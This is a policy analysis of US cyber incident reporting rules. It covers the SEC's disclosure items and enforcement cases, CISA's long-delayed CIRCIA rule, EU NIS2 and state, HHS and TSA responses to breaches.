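### Blackmail and enforcement

In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that its victim, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the gang's attack. Item 1.05 was not yet in force, so the complaint had little legal basis, but bank groups cite it as proof that criminals can use the rule against their victims. According to SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), gangs have used it this way more than once.

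Consumer groups answered that the threat is empty, because a company has nothing to disclose if an attack is immaterial and must disclose it anyway if it is material. This is right for clear cases. In an unclear one, a gang can still threaten a company with months of questions from the SEC about why it judged the attack immaterial. But a gang that has already encrypted a company's files and stolen its customers' data has much stronger threats available, so the threat of a complaint to the SEC probably seldom decides whether the company pays.

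By May 2026 the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, according to ComplianceHub. Its cyber disclosure cases concerned older attacks. In December 2024, for example, the bank Flagstar paid $3.5 million to settle claims about an attack in January 2021. A day after learning that attackers had taken Social Security numbers and account balances, Flagstar had told investors that it had no evidence of access to customer information.

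The most important case was against SolarWinds. Hackers had used the company's network software to break into its customers' systems in 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. The SEC also made the novel argument that poor cybersecurity broke the law requiring companies to keep proper internal accounting controls. If the courts had accepted this argument, the SEC could have punished weak security without having to show that a company had misled anyone.

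In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including that claim, reasoning that accounting controls exist to keep financial information accurate. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already objected to settlements with four companies that were victims of the SolarWinds hack, and wanted the agency to treat hacked companies as crime victims. One industry lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026) thought the SEC was giving up the role of "cyber auditor" but would still punish false statements.

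### Should the SEC keep the rule?

In May 2025 the five associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, and in April 2026 they asked it to rescind Item 106 as well. They object mainly that companies must announce an attack while it is still going on, which can alert the attackers, attract others and take time from the people fighting the intrusion. Banks already file confidential reports with several federal agencies, which can warn other potential victims without telling the attackers.

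They add that early statements are likely to contain mistakes, which shareholders can sue over. Insurers may also cite a hasty filing to deny a claim. They think the national security exception helps little because a company has to make its case to the FBI in the first confused days of an attack. Most state laws also let companies delay for ordinary police investigations.

Consumer Reports' *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), which three other groups signed, replied that letting a company wait until it has dealt with an attack could leave investors uninformed for years, or perhaps forever. It cites an IBM report in which companies took an average of 258 days to identify and contain a breach. The public learned of the attacks on SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare long before the clean-up was finished, and the clean-up and criminal investigations still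 went ahead. The letter also cites an observer who, in February 2025, knew of no lawsuit arising from the new filings.

The record supports the associations' point that companies file in the middle of attacks, as the median of 4.5 days and the many amendments show. It supports the consumer groups on whether filings help attackers. The associations' 2026 letter explains how a filing could do so but cites no attack that a filing made worse. Most filings are also worded generally and omit how the attacker got in, so they tell hackers little and are less likely to help them.

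The associations also argue that the move to Item 8.01 proves Item 1.05 unnecessary, because companies are disclosing incidents under the older rules. This argument is weak because the companies moved at the request of SEC staff, and because Item 8.01 is voluntary and gives companies no reason to announce an attack they would rather hide. Without Item 1.05, investors would largely be back under the system in which Amir and colleagues found 47 withheld attacks. The associations reply that other rules already require companies to disclose material risks and forbid misleading statements, but those rules were also in force between 2010 and 2015, when companies withheld those attacks.

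The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists only three letters, from a bank, a manufacturers' association and the consumer groups.

The SEC has not acted on the petition, but its leadership is sympathetic to the broader complaint. Peirce and Uyeda voted against the rule in 2023. Under its chairman, Paul Atkins, the agency withdrew separate cyber proposals for investment advisers and market firms in June 2025, according to RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* (2025). In January 2026, Atkins announced a review of all of Regulation S-K to cut disclosures that a reasonable investor would not consider important (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). He has also declined to require specific disclosures about AI risks, saying the general rules already cover them.

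The SEC began its review with executive pay, proposing new rules on 13 November 2026, with reforms of the business, risk and governance requirements to follow, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). Item 106 covers risk and governance, so it is an obvious candidate for those later reforms. Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K, not Regulation S-K, so the SEC would have to take it up separately. Neither is among the disclosure proposals described in A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), a survey dated 23 November, so both remain in force.

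### Could a policymaker use the filings?

The rule is designed to inform investors, which makes it a flawed source of evidence about security. It requires companies to disclose an incident only if it is material, and materiality measures harm to shareholders. The theft of a million patients' records could be material for a small chain of clinics and immaterial for a giant insurer, although the patients lose the same thing. The disclosures therefore leave out many of the attacks that a security official would most want to study, and they exclude private companies, schools and public hospitals.

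The filings might occasionally reveal which industries a gang is attacking, or a weakness in software that several companies share, as Consumer Reports says they can. But only 26 companies filed in the first year, only six of them said anything about the attacker, and the rule doesn't require companies to disclose how the attack worked.

Item 106 looks more promising. Breach notices can't show whether a safeguard works, because nobody knows how many organisations without a breach lacked it. Under Item 106, companies file a statement every year whether or not they have had an incident, and the SEC requires them to tag the text so that software can extract it. In principle, a researcher could link those statements to later breaches.

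In practice the statements are too similar. SIFMA reports that companies describe similar frameworks, committees and reporting lines. It is well placed to know, though it also wants the requirement removed. It suggests that companies may be changing their processes to suit the rule and to match what others disclose. If so, the rule has influenced how companies manage security, for better or worse. But companies could also be copying one another's wording, and readers can't tell which from the statements alone. The rule also requires companies to describe processes rather than specific defences, so a company can comply without saying whether its staff use multi-factor authentication.

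The filings have been most useful as evidence about the disclosure rule itself. Because each one is public, dated and filed under a numbered item, SEC staff could see within five months that companies were using Item 1.05 for immaterial incidents, and law firms could then measure how much the staff's statement changed that. The bank associations and the consumer groups draw opposite conclusions from the same filings. Outsiders will not be able to study the reports that companies send to CISA under CIRCIA in this way, because the law keeps those reports confidential.

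## Why has the federal rule on reporting cyberattacks taken so long?

President Biden signed CIRCIA on 15 March 2022, but no company has yet had to file a report under it because the duty begins only when CISA's rule takes effect. Congress left CISA to decide which organisations must report and which attacks count. In early December 2026, the White House was still reviewing the final draft, 14 months after the statutory deadline.

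### What the law requires

Before CIRCIA, the government mostly relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. Congress became dissatisfied with this approach after the SolarWinds hack and a 2021 ransomware attack on the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). A Senate committee complained that no single agency could see all the attacks on critical infrastructure.

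A covered entity will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 72 hours start when the entity reasonably believes one has occurred. Suppose a water company finds its servers failing on Monday, and at 3 p.m. on Tuesday its staff conclude that an intruder is probably responsible. The company must report the incident by 3 p.m. on Friday, even if it has not confirmed the cause. If it pays a ransom at noon on Wednesday, it must report the payment by noon on Thursday. It must also update its report whenever it learns something substantially new.

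These reports are legally safer to write than breach notices. Members of the public can't obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act, a company keeps its legal privilege when it files one, and regulators can't base enforcement on its contents. But these protections don't cover the attack itself or answers that CISA obtains by subpoena, according to a security executive interviewed for *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

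If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report an incident, it can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, then ask the Justice Department to enforce the subpoena in court. A federal contractor could also lose government work. Lying to CISA is a crime, but the law sets no fine for failing to report. Laube and Böhme's model suggests that confidentiality alone won't make a company report if it expects no penalty for not reporting.

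CISA must also pass reports to other agencies within 24 hours, warn other potential victims, use the reports to assess how well security controls work, and publish anonymised findings every quarter. As written, these requirements come closer to evidence-generating disclosure than any of the state laws or the SEC's rule.

### How the dates slipped

The table compares each deadline or target with what happened. The dates come mainly from CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024); Poireault; and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

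| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | 15 March 2024 | CISA published it on 4 April 2024 |
| Final rule, by statute | 4 October 2025 | CISA missed the deadline |
| Town hall meetings | March 2026 | CISA held them in June 2026 |
| Final rule, first new target | May 2026 | CISA missed the target |
| Final rule, second new target | September 2026 | CISA sent a draft to the White House on 1 October |
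| White House review | About 30 December 2026, if it takes the full 90 days | Still under way in early December |

Congress allowed for about three-quarters of the wait so far, giving CISA two years to write a proposal and another 18 months to finish the rule. The SEC moved much faster, publishing a proposal by May 2022 and adopting it in July 2023, but its rule covers only listed companies.

CISA used the first two years to consult. It received 131 written comments in 2022, held ten public meetings around the country and ran separate sessions for each industry. The public then had until July 2024 to comment on the proposal. After that CISA took no formal step for more than a year and a half. The May 2026 target appeared in August 2025 in a regulatory agenda that the government posted only briefly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to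 2026* (2025).

Crowell & Moring's *DHS Announces Virtual Town Halls on CIRCIA Final Rule* described the town halls as the first regulatory action on CIRCIA in nearly two years. CISA wanted ideas for "refining the scope and burden" of the rule, according to its notice, quoted in PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Then funding for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, lapsed, and the meetings slipped from March to June. Even if they had been held in March, CISA could hardly have finished the rule by May.

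### Who would have to report?

Congress limited the law to 16 critical infrastructure sectors but let CISA choose which organisations within them to cover. CISA proposed covering every organisation larger than the federal limits for a small business, and certain types of smaller ones, such as some hospitals and defence contractors. It estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations, nearly 70 times the number of companies listed on American exchanges.

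The total is so high because the sectors are broad. They include commercial facilities, food and agriculture, and information technology, as well as power, water and nuclear plants. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), most companies operate in at least one of them. So a large food manufacturer could have to report an attack on its office computers even if the food supply was not at risk.

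CISA made the rule so broad because it needs reports from many industries to tell a coordinated campaign from unrelated attacks. It expected the rule to cost $2.6 billion between 2023 and 2033, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. Industry's share comes to about $4,400 for each covered entity over the period, and the combined cost comes to about $12,000 for each of the 210,525 reports CISA expected. CISA's summary gives figures for the costs but describes the benefits only in words.

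The biggest cost to industry is reading and understanding the rule, followed by preserving records, since companies would have to keep evidence of a reported incident for two years, and then filing the reports. Covering fewer organisations would therefore save money even for those that are never attacked, while a stricter definition of a reportable incident would save money only for those that are. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many speakers at the June town halls wanted CISA to drop the size test altogether. CISA made no commitment and asked for specific suggestions on how to adjust the criteria for each industry.

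### Which incidents are substantial?

Under the proposal, an incident is substantial if it leads to any one of four results:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's systems, such as a large theft of data
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of its operations, such as a higher risk of a chemical leak
- a disruption of its ability to do business, such as a ransomware attack that stops a hospital from operating
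- unauthorised access that came through a supplier, such as a cloud company or the maker of a program it uses

An incident counts only if it has caused harm. Blocked phishing emails and failed logins don't count, and a website outage of a few minutes usually doesn't either. But the same outage might count for a company whose business is webmail, because CISA expects organisations to judge each case on its facts. That makes the definition flexible but hard for a company to apply in the first hours of an attack. CISA encourages any organisation in doubt to report anyway or to call and ask.

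Congress set a minimum for what counts as a reportable incident, which CISA can raise but not lower. The statute lists four results of an incident and qualifies the first two with "substantial" or "serious", but not the last two, business disruption and access through a supplier. CISA decided that a business disruption must still have some significance. It did not apply a similar limit to access through a supplier, so even a minor intrusion of that kind is reportable.

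The choice comes from the SolarWinds hack, where an intrusion that looked trivial at any one customer could be part of a national emergency. Suppose hackers break into a software company and use its access to look around the networks of 5,000 covered entities. Each would have to report within days of finding out. CISA would know how far the attack had spread, but it would also have 5,000 reports containing much the same information.

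Companies must also report attacks on systems they do not consider critical, if the results are bad enough. Many commenters wanted to limit the rule to critical systems, but CISA answered that its approach spares companies from deciding in advance which systems those are. It also refused to limit the rule to a list of attack methods, since a list would miss new methods, which CISA most wants to learn about.

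### Too many reports, or too few?

Companies warned CISA as early as 2022 that a low threshold would overwhelm it with minor reports, and speakers repeated the warning in June 2026. The volume in CISA's own estimate does not look overwhelming. CISA expected 210,525 reports by the end of 2033, which would be about 26,000 a year, or 72 a day, if reporting had begun in 2026 as the statutory timetable implied. Only one in twelve covered entities would file in a typical year.

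The estimate depends on companies reporting only what they have to. If every covered entity also reported one incident a year that it wasn't sure it had to report, CISA would receive 13 times as many reports. Lawyers might well recommend doing so, since the reports are confidential and a company that wrongly stays silent risks a subpoena. The companies with the most to hide could still choose not to report, because there is no fine. CISA could then receive too many reports of minor incidents and too few of serious ones.

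CISA replied that the statutory minimum already excludes routine incidents, and that software and a well-designed form would help it handle a large number of reports. It accepted that extra reports must become less useful at some point, but was more worried about getting too few. After the SolarWinds hack, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told senators that spotting a threat means connecting pieces of information, and that having more pieces makes a pattern easier to see.

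A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a campaign hits five organisations, and CISA notices it only if at least two of them report. If each reports with probability p, the chance of noticing is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴.

If a campaign hits five organizations and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, CISA has a 26% chance of spotting the campaign. If each has a 60% chance of reporting, CISA's chance rises to 91%. Tripling the reporting rate more than triples the chance of spotting the campaign because CISA needs at least two reports to make a match.

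But this assumes somebody reads every report. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a month and 50 of them contain something CISA could use to warn others. A strict threshold produces 100 reports, 20 of them useful, while a loose one produces all 1,000. Analysts who have time to read 300 would get through every report under the strict threshold and find the 20 useful ones. Under the loose threshold, they would find about 15 if they picked 300 at random. The loose threshold does better only if they can read more than 400, or if software can help them pick out the useful reports. If the software doubled the share of useful reports among the 300 they read, they would find about 30.

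The right reporting threshold depends on how many people and how much software CISA has, which is a reason to worry about its staffing. It also depends on what the reports are for. Congress did not write a statement of purpose into CIRCIA, and commenters asked CISA to supply one. One commenter, G. Rattray, pointed out that studying attackers and studying victims' weaknesses would call for different reports. CISA settled on several purposes, including early warning, tracking trends and research. Early warning needs quick reports, even if they contain mistakes, while research on which defences work needs complete, comparable reports and would benefit from reports of small incidents as well as large ones.

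Town hall participants also warned that a database describing companies' networks, their defences and the security holes they have not yet fixed would be an attractive target for hackers. CISA acknowledged this risk and seemed open to asking for less detail.

### More than three dozen other rules

By 2024 the federal government already had more than three dozen requirements to report cyber incidents, and more were planned. Nuclear plants report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defence contractors to the Pentagon, and telephone companies to the Federal Communications Commission. Some electricity companies report incidents both to CISA and to their industry's information-sharing centre. Every state also has its own breach notification law.

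Former senator Rob Portman, one of CIRCIA's sponsors, has said that Congress intended it to be the main way for companies to report cyber incidents to the federal government, according to *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization*, a 2025 article on the law firm Wiley's website. But the statute gives CISA no power to change other agencies' rules, so a company that has to report to another agency must still do so, even if the two sets of requirements conflict.

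Instead, CIRCIA created a council of federal agencies to make the rules more consistent. The council's work led to *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, a report that DHS sent to Congress in September 2023. It found that the rules have two main purposes. Most federal rules protect national security, the economy or public safety, and they tend to require reports to an agency on short deadlines. The others, including nearly all state laws, protect consumers, privacy or investors, and they often allow more time and require notice to the people affected. These different purposes explain much of the variety and limit how far the rules can be merged. For example, a letter telling patients that their records have leaked doesn't give other hospitals the technical warning they need.

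The DHS report proposed a model definition of a reportable incident and a model form. CISA used both as far as its statute allowed, but other agencies did not have to. A White House strategy and implementation plan, also from 2023, called for an initiative to harmonise cyber rules more broadly but gave no time frame for the later steps, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

CIRCIA allows a company to skip the report to CISA if it has reported the same incident to another federal agency. The other agency's rule must require substantially similar information on a substantially similar schedule, and the two agencies must have agreed to share reports. The timing condition alone is hard to meet, since the federal health rule, for example, allows up to 60 days, while CIRCIA allows 72 hours. Reports to state governments cannot qualify.

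CISA's proposal did not name any existing rule that would qualify. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* criticised the proposal for greatly expanding reporting duties without harmonising the old ones. The most obvious first step is an agreement with the Pentagon, which could spare almost a quarter of all covered entities from reporting twice. According to Poireault, the proposal covers 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that already report incidents to the Pentagon.

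At a House hearing in March 2025, industry witnesses objected to the number of cybersecurity rules companies must follow. The Edison Electric Institute (2025), which represents electric utilities, testified that its members must also comply with many state, local and tribal cybersecurity requirements. Schwartz (2025), speaking for a coalition that includes Microsoft, Google and Cisco, said companies constantly have to update their charts of what each rule requires, which he called a poor use of limited security resources. These witnesses have an interest in lighter regulation, but the staff who respond to an attack often have to help fill in the forms too, and each extra form takes time away from stopping the attack.

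### Staff losses and a change of government

Most of the arguments about scope, thresholds and overlap were on record by November 2022, when the first round of comments closed. They help explain why the rule is hard to write, but not why CISA missed its 2025 deadline.

About 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's workforce, left in the first months of President Trump's second term. An internal memo recorded that virtually all of the agency's senior officials had gone, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences*. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that CISA probably needed about 600 more people and might take a year to hire them. By late November it had added more than 200 and expected over 400 more.

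The evidence that these losses delayed the rule is circumstantial, and CISA also had hundreds of comments to work through. Still, a regulator that loses a third of its staff and most of its leaders will struggle to finish the broadest rule it has ever written. The losses also weaken the answer CISA gave in 2024, when it still had the staff, to the fear of over-reporting.

The new administration also wanted to look at the proposal again. CIRCIA had support from both parties, but the proposal came from the Biden administration. By 2025 there was "widespread agreement" on the need to revisit or rescind it, according to Wiley's *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization*. Wiley's clients include companies that would have to comply, so this probably overstates the consensus. In March 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted incident reporting to make sense to industry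 and not be "overly burdensome", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

In late September, Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). In November the White House announced a reorganisation of its cyber teams and said the president had nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to lead Cairncross's office, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. Davies knows the Pentagon's side of the overlapping requirements for defence contractors, which could help, but the change could also mean another review by new people.

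### What Europe did

The European Union set its reporting duties earlier and is now trying to simplify them. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to report a breach of personal data to a national authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, they must also tell the people affected. In December 2022, nine months after CIRCIA, the EU adopted a second cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors.

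NIS2 requires an organisation to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These stages are a sensible way to balance speed and completeness, because officials can act on the warning and researchers can use the final report. CIRCIA requires supplements when new facts emerge, but sets no fixed deadline for a complete account. NIS2 also covers incidents that could cause severe disruption but have not yet done so, whereas CISA's proposal requires actual harm.

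Passing a law first did not guarantee prompt results in the EU. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and the next month the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal where organisations could report under several EU laws at once. It also proposed that organisations report breaches to data protection authorities only when the risk is high, and within 96 hours instead of 72. American companies are likewise asking CISA for fewer duplicate reports and a higher reporting threshold. Companies that operate in both the EU and the United States will still have to compare two sets of definitions.

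### What has the delay cost?

The clearest harm from the delay is lost information. By CISA's estimate, about 2,200 reports go unfiled each month without the rule. There are no quarterly findings based on compulsory reports from all 16 sectors, and officials can't compare, say, how attackers get into hospitals and water companies.

For now, federal civilian agencies and some pipeline, rail, airline and electricity companies have to report incidents to CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* says only the agencies do, but CISA's proposal lists other regulators' rules that already require the companies to report to it. Reporting is voluntary for everyone else, so those reports may be as biased a sample as the forensic reports that lawyers commission.

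CISA has improved the voluntary system while the final rule is pending. On 9 November 2026 it released a more detailed form, on which people reporting an incident state whether it involved malware, deception, hacking or an insider. The form describes attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, which makes reports much easier to compare. CISA has not said whether it will use this form under the final rule.

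It is harder to know what the delay has achieved. CISA acknowledged that many commenters wanted a lighter burden, clearer definitions and a better fit with other federal rules, and it was considering options. At the town halls it repeatedly asked critics for exact wording and objective tests, which suggests it was looking for changes it could use. But the draft is not public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), another Wiley article, found it unclear how much CISA had changed.

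Fein and colleagues expect the requirements to stay much the same, with good reason, because Congress fixed the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines and the minimum definition of a reportable incident. CISA can still cover fewer organisations, ask for less detail and sign agreements with other agencies. It could have done all of this in 2025, so a better rule would not show that the extra year was necessary. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. The text will then show whether CISA kept the size test and whether defence contractors still have to report twice.

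## Has incident data led to better security rules?

CIRCIA requires CISA to use the incident reports it collects to judge which defences work. Other agencies have collected reports for years, long enough for some to have influenced a rule. Tracing each case from the reports to the analysts to the resulting rule can help show whether they did, as can asking whether officials could have written the same rule from news stories and private research.

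### California's twenty controls

Since 2012 companies have had to tell California's attorney general about any breach affecting more than 500 residents. The California Department of Justice's *California Data Breach Report* (2016) covers the first four years of these notices, a total of 657 breaches involving more than 49 million records. Hackers and malware caused 54% of the breaches and exposed 90% of the records. At retailers 90% of breaches were hacks, while in health care 54% involved lost or stolen equipment or papers, compared with 16% in other industries.

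California already required businesses to use "reasonable security procedures and practices", but the statute didn't list any. Harris's office named 20 controls published by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, such as keeping an inventory of devices, patching software and limiting administrators' accounts. The office declared that a company lacked reasonable security if it failed to adopt every control that applied to it. *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, called this "a striking effort to regulate-by-report".

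The list did not come from the breach reports, though this resembles the path from reports to rules that supporters of evidence-generating disclosure have in mind. Federal agencies first drew up the controls in 2008, four years before companies began reporting to the attorney general. Harris's staff matched the controls to the types of breach they would have helped against, such as encryption for stolen laptops and staff training for misdirected emails. The matches are sensible, but state law did not require companies to report which controls they had, so the staff could not compare companies that used them with companies that did not.

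The most striking fact about causes also came from outside the notices. Harris wrote in her introduction that nearly all the software flaws behind the Californian breaches had been fixable for more than a year. But the body of the report attributes the figure, 99.9%, to the telecoms company Verizon's annual breach studies, and it describes Verizon's data. Private investigators had already supplied the best evidence for patching.

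The controls also lack legal force. The report carries a disclaimer that it is not state policy, and Cooley's *Reasonable Security Defined* (2016), another law firm's alert, told companies that the recommendations were not binding. A critic on JD Supra argued that the 20 controls, with 100 or more sub-controls, were an unrealistic minimum for most businesses. California's 2018 privacy act lets people sue over breaches caused by a lack of reasonable security, but it does not name the controls.

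The notices had more influence on a smaller matter, their own wording. Staff who read them found many hard to understand and, in an earlier report, recommended a change. In 2015 the legislature required companies to use plain headings such as "What Happened" and "What You Can Do". Staff could also use the notices to check whether a law was working. A law that took effect in 2015 required companies to offer free identity theft protection after breaches of Social Security or driver's licence numbers, and the share of such breaches with no offer fell from 30% to 15%. In both cases the notices contained all the information staff needed, and nobody would have had a full set without a duty to file them.

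It is harder to show that the office's advice improved security. It had urged health care organisations to encrypt portable devices in both of its earlier reports, and the share of health care breaches that involved lost or stolen equipment fell from 68% in 2012 to 39% in 2015. In other industries the share fell from 21% to 13%. The health care drop was much larger in percentage points (29 against 8) but similar in proportion (43% against 38%). A rise in hacking would also lower the share, even if hospitals lost just as many laptops.

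Good data on notification times did not settle whether the law should set a fixed deadline. The median company took 30 days from discovering a breach to notifying its victims, and a quarter took more than 50. Harris's office opposed a fixed deadline, arguing that 30 or 45 days would be too long in many cases and too short in others, and that companies might treat the limit as the norm. California has since adopted a 30-day limit.

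### The health department's proposal

HHS, unlike California's attorney general, could use the breach reports it receives to write a binding rule. In 2003 it issued the Security Rule under HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, setting standards for protecting electronic patient records. It last revised the rule in 2013. In January 2025 it proposed a much stricter version that would require encryption, multi-factor authentication and regular tests in which experts try to break in.

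HHS's proposal, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), relies heavily on reported breaches. Breaches affecting 500 or more people rose from 302 in 2018 to 725 in 2023, and the number of people affected rose from 12.5 million to 113 million. The duty to report dates from 2009, so new notification laws can't explain the rise, though better detection might explain some of it. Bourque's *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (2026) describes the proposal as a response to this increase.

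HHS had other grounds, including new technology, court decisions and advice from a committee it must consult by law. Its evidence about weak security came from its own investigations and from audits from 2016 and 2017, which showed that organisations were not complying consistently with the existing rule. Mandatory reports contributed indirectly, because HHS investigates every reported breach affecting 500 or more people and can ask what went wrong, whatever the organisation wrote on the form.

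The counts also went into the economic case. HHS could not predict how many breaches the rule would prevent, so it calculated how many the rule would have to prevent to pay for itself. It put the cost to health organisations and their contractors at $2.25 billion a year and the cost of a breach at $498 for each person affected:

$2.25 billion ÷ $498 ≈ 4.5 million people

In the worst years, breaches affected an average of 64.6 million people, and the rule would break even with a 7% reduction in that number. In quieter years it would need a 16% reduction. HHS then repeated the calculation using $11.1 million per breach. On that basis, the rule would have to prevent 30% of large breaches in a bad year (202 of 669) and 59% in a quiet one.

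The two answers differ so much because one uses a cost per person and the other a cost per breach. For the same bad year, $498 a person gives a total of about $32 billion, while $11.1 million a breach gives about $7.5 billion. Both unit costs come from annual studies by IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, so the result depends as much on private research as on mandatory reports.

The cost per person is the less believable of the two, because a breach of 100 million records does not cost a thousand times as much as a breach of 100,000. At $498 per person, the Change Healthcare breach, which affected 192.7 million people, would have cost $96 billion. UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, put its own costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion. Other companies also lost money, but almost certainly not enough to make up the difference. The 30% to 59% range is therefore probably more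 accurate, which makes the rule much harder to justify.

The calculation also leaves out employers that sponsor health plans, which would bear half of the $9.3 billion first-year cost. HHS had no breach data for them, but it noted that the break-even percentage would be similar with them included if they had breaches at the same rate as the others.

HHS could probably have made most of its case without mandatory reports. The attack on Change Healthcare was national news, and the measures in the proposed rule closely follow existing guidelines. But only the reports could provide a consistent count over six years, which showed that breaches were growing before that attack. The reports gave HHS a reason to act and showed the scale of the problem, but they had little effect on what the proposed rule would require.

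So far the work has not produced a rule. HHS published the proposal two weeks before President Biden left office and planned to finish it by May 2026. According to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026), the government's 2026 regulatory agenda lists it as a "long-term action" and gives July 2027 as the date for a final decision. Such dates are only projections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

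The proposal could still be adopted after a long delay. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), HHS took from July 2010 to January 2013 to finish an earlier set of changes. A privacy proposal from the end of President Trump's first term stalled throughout the Biden presidency and began advancing again in 2026. Until HHS acts, the 2013 version stays in force.

### One pipeline, two directives

Regulators moved much faster after ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline on 7 May 2021. The pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the East Coast, and the company shut it for several days. Less than three weeks later the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, ordered the most important pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a security coordinator and review their defences. In July a second directive required specific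 protections against ransomware. Before these directives the TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines, although GAO had criticised its oversight of pipelines in 2018.

These orders were not based on a dataset of pipeline attacks. The public learned of the Colonial attack because the fuel stopped, and learned the cause from people close to the investigation. In June 2021 Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that the attackers had used an old remote access account without multi-factor authentication. A mandatory report would have added little to this information, though it might have reached the government sooner. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators that his agency had heard about the attack from the FBI, not from Colonial.

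The attack therefore led to a reporting duty, whereas supporters of such duties hope that reporting will lead to better security. The case also shows why officials might want data from more than one incident. They could learn from Colonial's experience that one operator had left an account poorly protected, but not how many others had done the same or which protections would suit pipeline control equipment. Operators complained that the July directive was too prescriptive, and in 2022 the TSA rewrote it to set goals and let them choose how to meet them. Industry would probably have complained anyway, but reports from many operators might have helped the TSA write a better first version.

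The TSA could act so quickly because the law allows it to issue security directives without first seeking public comment. In November 2024, it proposed a permanent rule through the ordinary, slower process.

### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

An investigation can reveal more about an incident than a reporting form. In February 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private-sector experts, under President Biden's 2021 executive order. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes the board as loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. CISA managed and funded it, according to MeriTalk.

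The Board completed three investigations. The first concerned Log4Shell, a flaw in a free software component built into a vast number of products. In July 2022 the Board reported that vulnerable copies would probably remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found no authoritative source on how often attackers had exploited the flaw, partly because reporting was still largely voluntary.

The second investigation, published in August 2023, looked at Lapsus$, a gang that included teenagers. Its members had hijacked victims' phone numbers to intercept login codes sent by text message. The Board urged companies to stop relying on such codes and urged regulators to make phone numbers harder to steal. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against number theft that November, but it had proposed them in 2021, so the Board can at most have sped them up.

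The Board's third report, in April 2024, had the clearest effect. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior American officials. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial key. The report revealed that the company admitted to the Board in November 2023 that this explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024. A breach notice would never have contained this, and reporters would have struggled to uncover it without the Board's access.

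Microsoft then expanded its security programme and tied part of its executives' pay to security. The programme had started in November 2023, so the Board probably strengthened it rather than caused it. No binding rule followed. Still, the investigation addressed a gap in notification laws. Law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, whose book Kesari cites, argue that data security law concentrates on the organisations that hackers attack and neglects the companies whose vulnerable software let the hackers in.

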